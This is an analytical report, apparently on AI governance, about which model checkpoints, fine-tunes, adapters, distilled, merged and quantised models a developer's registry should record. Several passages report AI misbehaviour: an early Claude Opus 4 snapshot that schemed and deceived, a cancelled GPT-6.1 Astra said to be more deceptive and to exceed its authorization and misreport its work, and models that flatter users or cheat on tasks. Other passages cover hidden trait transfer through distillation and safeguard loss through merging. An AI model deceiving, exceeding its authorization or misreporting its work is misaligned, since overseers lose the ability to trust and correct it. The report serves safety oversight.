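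Engineers also go back to old checkpoints on purpose. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training runs as "often plagued" by instabilities and loss spikes, sudden rises in prediction error that can harm the finished model. Engineers can return to a checkpoint from before the spike, change a setting and continue. There may then be two different files for step 500,000, one from the abandoned path and one from the new one, so the step number alone can't identify a checkpoint.

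The third reason is research, and research projects are the ones that publish figures. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, trained its Pythia models for 143,000 steps each and published 154 checkpoints per model. These are one from before training, one for every 1,000 steps, and ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. According to *Pythia* (2023), every model saw its data in the same order, so researchers can link a checkpoint to the exact data behind it. A developer would do well to record each checkpoint's position in the training data too, so that staff can tell at once which checkpoints came before a faulty batch.

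Other developers publish much less. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some models in the BLOOM series have only three partly trained checkpoints and that Cerebras-GPT has none. The Allen Institute has published more for its later models. *Olmo 3* (2025) announces the release of all intermediate checkpoints, along with the final model from each stage of training. Frontier companies rarely publish how often they save checkpoints or how many they keep.

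Storage is unlikely to limit how many checkpoints are recorded. If the example model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up two terabytes and all 120 take up 240. At roughly $20 per terabyte a month, that costs about $4,800 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of the run. Testing is much more expensive. A study of memorization in Pythia used seven evenly spaced checkpoints for most experiments because evaluating every checkpoint would have cost too much. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which abilities appear, used about 20 per model.

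### How abilities grow during a run

A model's loss usually falls smoothly during pretraining, apart from spikes, but its benchmark scores change less regularly. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores on How2Bench, a test of how-to instructions, for checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

| Point in training | Score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Step 46,000 | 2.61 | – |
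| Step 93,000 | 4.74 | 2.13 |
| Step 187,000 | 7.10 | 2.36 |
| Step 371,000 | 7.66 | 0.56 |
| Step 743,000 | 8.84 | 1.18 |
| Step 928,646, end of pretraining | 10.43 | 1.59 |
| After midtraining | 22.29 | 11.86 |
| After post-training | 27.36 | 5.07 |

Each row down to step 743,000 represents about twice as much training as the one before, but the gains in score differ by a factor of four. The last fifth of pretraining raised the score more than the previous doubling of training did. Midtraining, a further stage with a different mixture of data, then more than doubled the score. Some of the late gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. A stage like midtraining can be short. In OLMo 3, the second stage had about 3% as many steps as the first, according to the checkpoint lists in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

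Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in ability are real. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were almost absent in smaller models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has k steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the scorer gives no credit unless every step is right. Then

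chance of full marks = pᵏ

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 32-step task on only 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds on 19%, and at 99% on 72%. Gradual improvement at each step therefore produces a sharp rise in the task score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic problems with partial credit, the scores improved smoothly instead of jumping.

Their argument doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities still appeared only once a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. Both papers mainly compare separate models, but there is also evidence from single runs. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, models abruptly get better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The change appears as a small bump in the loss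 curve. In a run of 10 trillion tokens with 120 evenly spaced checkpoints, it would be over long before the first checkpoint.

A jump that comes from the scoring method can matter to a registry as much as any other. An attack on a computer network that fails at step 31 of 32 does much less damage than one that succeeds, so the all-or-nothing score measures the danger. But it gives little warning, so evaluators who want to predict what the next checkpoint will do should track a score with partial credit, such as the average number of steps completed.

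Because jumps are hard to predict, a developer that records only some checkpoints should keep the files of those in between for a while. Suppose the 64th checkpoint of the example family can't do some dangerous task and the 120th can. Evaluators can test the checkpoint halfway between them, then keep halving the range in which the ability appeared. About six tests can find the first checkpoint that has it. This only works if the ability doesn't disappear after it first appears.

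### Rules for pretraining checkpoints

The registry keeper could record every saved file, one checkpoint per week, or one each time the training compute doubles. The keeper could also choose based on what people do with the weights, and record either the branch points, from which someone started a new line of training, or whatever people and agents use. To compare these rules, suppose that one team started a fine-tune from the 100th checkpoint while pretraining was still running, and that nobody used any pretraining checkpoint for anything else.

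| Rule | Entries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every saved file | 120 | Many entries for nearly identical weights |
| Every week, and at the end | 13 | The gap in compute depends on how many chips are running |
| Each doubling from 10²⁴ FLOP, and at the end | 7 | The longest gap comes when the model is strongest |
| Branch points | 2 | Misses weights that nobody has built on |
| Any checkpoint in use | 0 | Misses weights that a thief could use |

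The doubling rule is the best default. Each of the 120 checkpoints adds 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the rule picks the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th, 32nd and 64th, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run ends at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, before the next doubling at 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the seventh entry is the final checkpoint, the 120th.

Recording a checkpoint each time training compute doubles spaces the entries roughly evenly in loss. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, twice as much compute lowers loss by about 10% at any scale. With fixed intervals, later checkpoints are too close together. From about the 15th on, each has less than 1% lower loss than the one before, which is within the variation Pistillo and Villalobos attribute to chance, and the last two differ by about 0.13%. The law describes separate models trained to completion, so it only approximates checkpoints within one run.

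The doubling rule's weakness is that it leaves a gap between the 64th and 120th checkpoints, which is 47% of the run. For OLMo 2, *Tracing Morphology* doubles from step 1,000 to step 512,000, then fills a similar gap by adding steps 600,000, 700,000 and 800,000 and four more checkpoints in the last 2% of the run. In the example family, the branch point at the 100th checkpoint helps fill the gap. If nobody had branched there, the registry keeper could add an entry around the 90th.

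Branch points should have entries because any fault in the parent passes to everything made from it. The end of each stage is usually a branch point too, and recording it would include short stages like OLMo's midtraining, which the doubling rule would miss. To keep the list short, the company can ask teams to start new work only from checkpoints that already have entries, or to create an entry first.

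Any checkpoint that is used should have an entry, however little it differs from its neighbours. The registry keeper can't rely on people to report use, because an automated agent may load the newest checkpoint to write training data or test code without anyone choosing that file. The software that loads weights should log their hash each time and raise an alert if the hash has no entry.

Together, the doubling rule and the branch points give eight entries for pretraining, seven more than the cutoffs alone would. These entries don't affect the model's legal status in the EU, where the Commission treats the whole run as part of one model's lifecycle.

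### Reinforcement learning snapshots

The doubling rule fails for reinforcement learning if it counts total compute. In the example family, reinforcement learning adds only a quarter to the total, so none of the reinforcement learning snapshots before the last would get an entry. The count therefore has to restart when reinforcement learning begins. The rule then suits the pattern in Shen and colleagues' chess models, where each tenfold increase in compute brought a fixed gain, and so each doubling did too.

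The rule picks the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and 32nd snapshots, and the 40th because it is the last. The early ones matter because a model may learn to reason within the first few percent of extra compute, as DeepSeek's did. The 32nd and 40th already have entries under the cutoffs, so the rule adds five, for a total of 18 of the 40.

After pretraining, calendar intervals are a poor guide to which checkpoints to record. A few steps can then change a model a lot, so open developers save checkpoints more often. The instruction-following version of OLMo 2 7B has public checkpoints every 60 steps up to step 360, whereas pretraining ran for more than 900,000 steps.

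Later snapshots aren't always better. *How2Everything* found that post-training raised the How2Bench score of the 7B model but slightly lowered that of the 1B model, from 6.39 to 5.96. A developer may also release an earlier snapshot because the last one flatters users or cheats on tasks. The registry should therefore record which snapshot the developer released and why it rejected any later ones. If a different snapshot scores highest on a test of dangerous capabilities, it needs an entry too, because it shows what capabilities a thief could obtain.

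### The snapshot tested and the snapshot released

Developers test snapshots throughout training, so a published result can describe weights that no customer has ever used. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes an assessment by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. In Apollo's tests, an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic released a later snapshot. The card also describes early versions that obeyed harmful system prompts, which Anthropic traced partly to a dataset that engineers had accidentally left out of fine-tuning. Someone who attached Apollo's warning to "Claude Opus 4" rather than to the early snapshot would misjudge the released model.

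The opposite mistake is to credit the product with a score that only an earlier version achieved. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. When ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one tested in December. The two versions also ran with different amounts of computing power, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the change in weights.

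The same ambiguity affects claims from August 2026. *GPT 6*, a running compilation of news about OpenAI's model, quotes the company crediting some mathematical results to "an internal version of Astra". OpenAI began releasing Astra about a month later. An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether customers got the same weights.

When a developer publishes a test result, it should state whether the tested weights are the released ones and, if not, what training came between the two.

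### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of two snapshots with one public name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In the first round, AISI found that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

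That looks like a doubling, but with so few attempts it could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test shows how easily. The two checkpoints together succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the 9 successes would fall among the 20 attempts at random, which can happen in 167,960 equally likely ways. The number of ways in which the first checkpoint gets x of them is

C(10, x) × C(10, 9 − x)

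where C(10, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts out of 10. There are 52,920 ways to get a split of 4 and 5, and another 52,920 to get 5 and 4. The remaining 62,120 are splits at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction, so

p = 62,120 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally capable checkpoints would differ by this much or more about 37% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this probability is 5% or less. Since the first checkpoint succeeded 3 times, the second would have needed to succeed in 9 of 10 attempts to reach that level. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so the 100 attempts could use 10 billion.

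But the test doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal, and other evidence suggests that the newer one is stronger. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and called the newer checkpoint "much stronger". Small gains per step could explain AISI's result. On a 32-step attack, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

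Epoch AI also shows how the shared name misled people. Critics had said that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but some of them were relying on benchmarks run on the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. In AISI's simulation, each finished 3 of 10 attempts. The companies Anthropic selected for access in April had the stronger version, which Epoch AI puts about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI had to make up its own labels, "Early" and "April", to tell the two versions apart. Part of the confusion also came from benchmarks on which both companies' models scored close to the maximum, which hid the remaining differences.

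A registry keeper should record two snapshots separately without waiting for statistical proof that they differ. Outsiders had access to both checkpoints, and AISI's results for one don't automatically hold for the other. Each entry should include the number of attempts behind each score. Without it, a score of 60% would make the newer checkpoint look twice as good as the older one. If the entry says "6 of 10", evaluators can see that they should run the test again before relying on the difference.

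### Unfinished and shelved weights

Security staff have good reason to want a record of every unfinished checkpoint. A thief who stole the 110th would need only another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to complete pretraining. With 10,000 H100 chips at half their peak speed, that would take about 12 days, compared with 140 days to pretrain the model from scratch. From the 60th checkpoint, it would take about 70 days. The thief would also need good training data. Training would be easier to resume from a recovery copy, which includes the training algorithm's internal state as well as the weights.

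An unfinished checkpoint's protection level should therefore depend on the capabilities it could reach with further training. The 110th checkpoint may score well below the danger threshold, but it should have nearly the same security as the finished model. A thief who stole the 2nd, which is less than 2% of the way through the run, would avoid very little of the training.

The argument against recording every checkpoint is that full entries for all 120 would take 240 hours to create and 480 hours a year to maintain, and most of their test fields would stay empty. Security staff can protect the files using only the file records, if these also state the compute used so far and the protection level. Under the recommended rules, only 26 of the 160 checkpoints get full entries, 12 more than under the cutoffs alone. This brings the example registry to 161 entries, which take 322 hours to create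 and 644 hours a year to maintain.

Deleting old checkpoints also reduces the risk of theft but makes later investigations harder. A reasonable compromise is for the company to delete most unrecorded checkpoints some months after release, once evaluators no longer need them to find when an ability appeared between two recorded checkpoints. It would keep the recorded checkpoints and any others that are the parent of a model still in use.

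A model still needs a record if its release is cancelled. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy. But *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it fell short on staying within its authorization and on reporting its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

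OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so a later product may descend from it. The registry would need separate entries for the base model and the cancelled version, because the deception may have come from the base model or from post-training. If it came from post-training, a new version built on the same base could be free of it. If it came from the base model, every version built on it would start with the same problem, and evaluators would need to test each one.

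## Deciding how to record fine-tunes, adapters, distilled, merged and compressed models

The example family's 1,370 files consist of 160 checkpoints and 1,210 derivatives. The combined cutoffs give 135 of the derivatives a full entry, nearly always because somebody uses them. The cutoffs don't depend on how engineers made a derivative, although that largely determines which of the parent's test results still apply to it. A registry keeper can give a derivative its own entry, add a line to its parent's entry, or rely on the file record that the training software writes.

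### Fine-tunes

Routine task tuning usually changes each weight only slightly and leaves the parent model's general abilities intact. A fine-tune for customer service, for example, learns a tone of voice and the company's returns policy. If nobody uses the fine-tune, the file record is enough, as long as it lists the parent, the training data and the purpose.

A team's own description isn't enough to classify a fine-tune as routine. The fine-tune on insecure code that revealed emergent misalignment could have been registered as "programming". Before a fine-tune goes into use, evaluators should therefore ask it and its parent the same short set of questions, covering refusals, honesty and the dangerous skill closest to the training data. If the answers match, the new entry can link to the parent's other results; otherwise, the fine-tune needs its own tests.

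### Versions without refusal training

A helpful-only version has its parent's abilities but not its safeguards, so it always needs its own entry, even if only two evaluators use it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls such models "pre-mitigation" and says they should be at least as capable as the released version on uncontroversial tasks.

A developer could use a snapshot from before safety training, but often none exists, because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. They then have to make a helpful-only version for the tests.

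Both ways of making a helpful-only version can give misleading results. An early snapshot lacks whatever the model learned later, so its scores may understate what the released model could do without safeguards. Training the refusals out of the final snapshot may add or damage some skills. The entry should therefore state which released version the helpful-only one stands in for and how their training differs.

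The example family's helpful-only fine-tune comes from the last snapshot and scores 62 on the hacking test. If the developer continues reinforcement learning until the main model scores 70, that fine-tune no longer shows the worst case, and evaluators need a new one.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers test whether an internal model refuses clearly harmful instructions even from authorised staff, because a malicious insider could do more harm with a model that has no filters. A helpful-only version fails that test by design. Its entry also has to control access, so it should list the people who may load it, the evaluation they need it for, and the date their access ends.

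Derived models also inherit missing safeguards. An employee who is tired of refusals might start an ordinary data-analysis fine-tune from the helpful-only version, and the new model's record would look routine in every field except the one naming its parent. Software can make the problem visible by copying a "no refusal training" mark to every descendant until an evaluator removes it.

### Adapters

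The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For each large table of weights W₀ in the base model, engineers train two much narrower tables, A and B, and the serving software adds their product to the original:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

where r, the rank, is the width of the narrow tables, and α controls the strength of the change. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million weights. At rank 8, A and B together have 160,000, or 0.16% as many.

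The adapter file therefore stores only a difference from one particular base, so the entry has to identify both the adapter and the base, with a hash for each. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 public adapters, 40 for each of two model families, and checked whether they would work on a specified base. Only six passed. Of those that loaded, 66% targeted a different base, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they would hardly change anything. The mismatches show what can happen when people choose a base by its family name, though many of these adapters work on their own base. "Adapter for the example model" would be as vague as a family name, since any of 160 checkpoints could be the base.

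One adapter can also belong to several base-adapter pairs. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) studied 874 adapters in a commercial image-generation service and found that 78.7% ran on a single base model. The other 186 or so ran on more than one, and a registry would need to record a separate pair for each base.

Users of that service also loaded several adapters at once. If the 1,000 adapters in the example family can be loaded two at a time, the number of combinations is

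1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

Choosing three adapters at a time gives over 166 million combinations. Even the 88 adapters in use give 3,828 pairs. Nobody can test all of these in advance, and two adapters that each passed a test alone could behave differently together, because the model then runs with both sets of changes.

The serving software can instead record each loading event, with the time, the user or job, the strength of each adapter, and the hashes of the base and every adapter. At about 200 bytes an event, a million events a day would take up 200 megabytes. The log shows which of the 499,500 combinations people use, and any combination in regular use can then get its own entry. For the most capable base models, the company could also have the software reject combinations that nobody has approved. This would slow down experiments, but it would prevent the first use of an untested combination,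 whereas the log would only record it.

Adapters can share one entry as a class if they have the same base, purpose and source of training data. Suppose 88 adapters are in use. Eighty are routine and fall into 10 classes of eight. The other eight each need their own entry because they change how the model handles security work or how much it does unsupervised. The registry then needs 18 adapter entries instead of 88.

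One bad adapter can go unnoticed among seven good ones. If evaluators test three of the eight at random, they have only a 3 in 8 chance of picking it. They should ask every adapter in the class a short set of refusal and honesty questions, and run the longer tests on only one or two. They should remove any adapter that fails the short test from the class.

### Distilled models

A student can have entirely new weights and much of an old model's ability, because distillation copies what the teacher does and ignores how its weights do it. In one form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token:

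loss = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher ÷ p_student)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "the" 60%, "a" 30% and "his" 10%, the student learns all three figures, whereas ordinary text would show it only one word. The loss reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so a network of any size or design can be the student. Other developers train the student only on text that the teacher has written, which carries less information per word but works even without access to the probabilities.

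A distilled model needs its own entry because it may share no weights with its teacher and may behave differently wherever the training data was sparse. The entry also needs a link to the teacher, which only a record made at the time of distillation can reliably provide. Tests that compare weights can't detect distillation into a fresh network, and the European Commission's count of training compute excludes the compute the developer used to train the teacher.

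### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The case for recording teachers became stronger in 2025, when Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. They found that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with them. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work. The basic experiment goes as follows:

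1. Give a teacher model a trait, for instance with a system prompt that tells it that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers.
3. Delete every answer that breaks the format or hints at the trait.
4. Fine-tune a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on the remaining numbers.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers.

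Cloud and colleagues found that student models acquired their teacher's preference. They also ran experiments with code and written-out reasoning as training data, and with misalignment as the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues extended the work with a teacher that favoured particular politicians. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

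Reading the data wouldn't have revealed this. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it did little better than guessing. But the effect was weaker when the teacher generated chess moves, a few animals became less popular after training, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

Cloud and colleagues explain the transfer by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. When these are the same, a small step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, which brings along the teacher's other distinguishing traits. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find some between such models, but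 it was much weaker. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo series and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
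| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models than within a single model.

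Researchers disagree more about the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model that had learned to favour wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training. However, Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, so adapters aren't strictly necessary.

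Developers can realistically end up with a teacher and student that share a starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that engineers often get better results by starting a student from weights derived from the teacher. The effect also occurs in larger models. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues note that the results there were more consistent than in models with public weights. But in all these experiments, the researchers planted the trait deliberately.

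A harmful trait can pass in the same way, and more data makes the transfer stronger. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students only on numbers from a teacher that they had made "evil". On 300 safety prompts, the control student gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.7%, 23.0% and 33.7% for students trained on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples. A pilot run with a small dataset could therefore look safe when the full run would not. Abilities also passed to students, whose mathematics scores improved when the numbers came from a teacher with extra training in mathematics.

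These experiments suggest that a distilled model's entry should record the teacher's hash, the teacher's instructions, the number of examples and the student's starting weights. The hash alone isn't sufficient because a system prompt can give a teacher a bias without changing its weights. The entry should also link to the teacher's own training data. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about the same bias could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where in their training documents the preference appeared.

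Staff should also keep the student's starting weights, because no one can calculate how the weights changed without them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can recover a hidden trait from those changes without knowing in advance what to look for. The paper demonstrated this only with animal preferences, and its method assumes that teacher and student share a base.

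The same fields belong in the record of any fine-tune trained on model-written text, whether or not its team calls this distillation. If investigators later find that the teacher model cheats on tests or hides mistakes, they can list every student model and test each one for the same fault, even if its training data looks clean.

### Merges

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights:

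merged = λ × first model + (1 − λ) × second model

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A more flexible method uses task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, and it represents what the fine-tuning changed:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

merged = base weights + λ₁ × first task vector + λ₂ × second task vector

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.70 in one fine-tune and 0.40 in another, so the task vectors at that position are +0.20 and −0.10. Adding both at full strength gives 0.60, and adding half of each gives 0.55, the plain average. Engineers can also subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour, and if that vector came from safety training, the merged model tends to lose its safeguards. Loading two LoRA adapters at once is the same addition, but it happens in memory and leaves no new file.

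Merging can remove safeguards even when no parent model is malicious. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models. As the share of base weights grew, the merged models became less safe, and their scores on a test of toxic output fell to about the base models' level. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, with Qwen's staying between 60% and 62%.

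The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model, and that it must be at least as safe as the base. The first point doesn't apply inside a frontier company, where the base model is secret. The second is doubtful for merges in general, since the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of their parents had.

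The effect of a bad parent model is easier to predict. Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that a single misaligned parent can dominate a merged model's safety behaviour. *AlignMerge* (2025), which summarises their work, reports that the merged model becomes easier to jailbreak and more toxic, while its scores on ordinary tasks stay largely the same. Evaluators who test only ordinary tasks would probably miss the change. The merging method also matters. SafeMERGE compares each layer of a fine-tuned model with a safe reference and restores the layers that have drifted too far. It reduced harmful outputs in versions of Llama-2 and Qwen with little loss of usefulness.

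A merge should therefore always have its own entry, with the hash of every parent, the method, and the value of λ for each parent. Until evaluators test the merge, its entry should show the worst result of any parent. If the developer averages the flaw-finding fine-tune, which scored 72 on the hacking test, with a customer-service fine-tune that scored 60, the merge should be recorded at 72, above the danger threshold. If any parent lacks refusal training, the merge should be recorded as lacking it too until someone shows otherwise.

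A merge has two or more parents, so a lineage that includes merges is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. Every link in the graph runs from parent to child, and no path leads back to its start. A registry with a single parent field can't represent this, which becomes a serious problem during an investigation.

Suppose again that faulty data entered the reinforcement learning just after the 25th snapshot, and that a merge combines a fine-tune of the 20th snapshot with a fine-tune of the 30th. If the registry allows only one parent and the team entered the fine-tune of the 20th, a search for affected models would miss the merge. The search has to trace the ancestry of every parent, because the merge may be affected if any of its ancestors was trained on the faulty data.

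### Quantised copies

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of 256 values at 8 bits, or one of 16 at 4 bits. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.8, the possible values are 0.00625 apart at 8 bits and 0.1 apart at 4 bits. A weight of 0.537 then becomes 0.5375 in the 8-bit copy and 0.5 in the 4-bit copy.

The tests show a similar difference between the two levels. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models 250 harmless questions with alarming wording and counted the refusals. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 18.6% at the usual 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. None of the individual 8-bit changes was statistically significant, and the largest was 3.6 percentage points. At 4 bits, four models changed significantly, and in opposite directions:

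| Model | Change in refusals of harmless questions at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +5.2 points |
| SmolLM2-360M | −7.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.2 points |

Refusing a harmless question is more an annoyance than a danger, and a model that refuses fewer harmless questions may still refuse harmful ones. Still, the results show that 4-bit rounding can change a model's behaviour a lot, and that averaging over several models can hide the change. Even two models from the same Qwen2.5 series changed in opposite directions. *Silent Alarm* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that quantisation usually weakens both safety and instruction-following, but can also make a model more likely to refuse. All the models in the refusal test were tiny by frontier standards, so a developer would need to repeat the test on its own models.

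An 8-bit copy can reasonably be a line in its parent's entry, with its hash, the number of bits, the quantisation method and the result of a short comparison. A 4-bit copy should get its own entry and its own refusal tests if people use it. Otherwise, it needs only the file record.

Any quantised copy needs the same protection as its parent. If the example model has a trillion parameters, its 16-bit weights take up two terabytes and a 4-bit copy about half a terabyte. A thief could copy the smaller file in a quarter of the time and run it on cheaper hardware.

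### The rules on the example family

Suppose two of the four quantised copies in use are 8-bit and the other two are 4-bit. The rules then give the following entries.

| Kind | Files | Full entry for | Additional fields | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 200 | Any in use, and any whose training affects safeguards | Data, purpose, comparison with parent | 41 |
| Adapters | 1,000 | Each class or individual pair in use | Exact base, members of the class | 18 |
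| Distilled models | 2 | All | Teacher, its instructions, amount of data, starting weights | 2 |
| Merges | 2 | All | Every parent, method, strength of each | 2 |
| Quantised copies | 6 | 4-bit copies in use | Bits, method, refusal tests | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,210** | | | **65** |

Including the 26 checkpoints, the family has 91 full entries, down from 161. They take 182 hours to create and 364 hours a year to maintain. The reduction comes entirely from grouping the adapters, because the two entries added for the extra distilled model and merge offset the two removed for the 8-bit copies. A developer whose adapters don't fall into clear classes would save much less, and any adapter combination in regular use would add an entry.

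All 1,210 derivatives keep their file records, whether or not they have a full entry.

### Public lineages on Hugging Face

Developers publish almost nothing about how many internal derivatives they have. The closest public evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing model weights. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2.94 million models there. Users created about 100,000 of them in 2022 and 1.15 million in 2025.

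*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) mapped the site's declared lineages as of 3 February 2026 and found 685,139 connected models.

| Kind | Models |
|---|---|
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Quantised copies | 124,908 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

The counts add up to more than the total, presumably because some models belong to more than one kind. Distilled models have no row. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees for the site from the same four types of derivative, so a distilled model trained from newly initialized weights would appear to have no ancestors.

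A model family can be large and span several generations. For example, Laufer and colleagues drew a tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 with 147 models in five generations.

Most models on Hugging Face are missing from its lineage map. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 29.6% of 1.92 million models had a tag for their base model, and 7.1% had listed training datasets. Some untagged models were trained from scratch and have no base model. But *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimates that over 60% of the site's lineage graph is unknown.

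The method used to derive a model is often unknown even when its parent is known. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that uploaders left more than half of the fields for licence and method of derivation empty. They trained software to fill the gaps from each model's tags and its configuration file, which holds the settings a program needs to load the weights. This raised the number of lineage chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. Quantised copies should be the easiest kind to label, but they have no single official marker, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to search model names and tags for terms such as "4bit".

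Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parent models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

A developer's internal models differ from this population, mostly in ways that make them easier to record. Hugging Face relies on millions of strangers to describe their own uploads, while a company controls its training software and storage and can refuse to save a file without a declared parent. It also knows its own training data and usually has only a few base models. But its files include many that people rarely upload, such as intermediate snapshots and helpful-only versions of unreleased models. Employees may also delete a fine-tune after a week, while a public model often stays online for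 years, so outsiders can still test it for undeclared parents. The proportions in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many adapters or merges a frontier company has.

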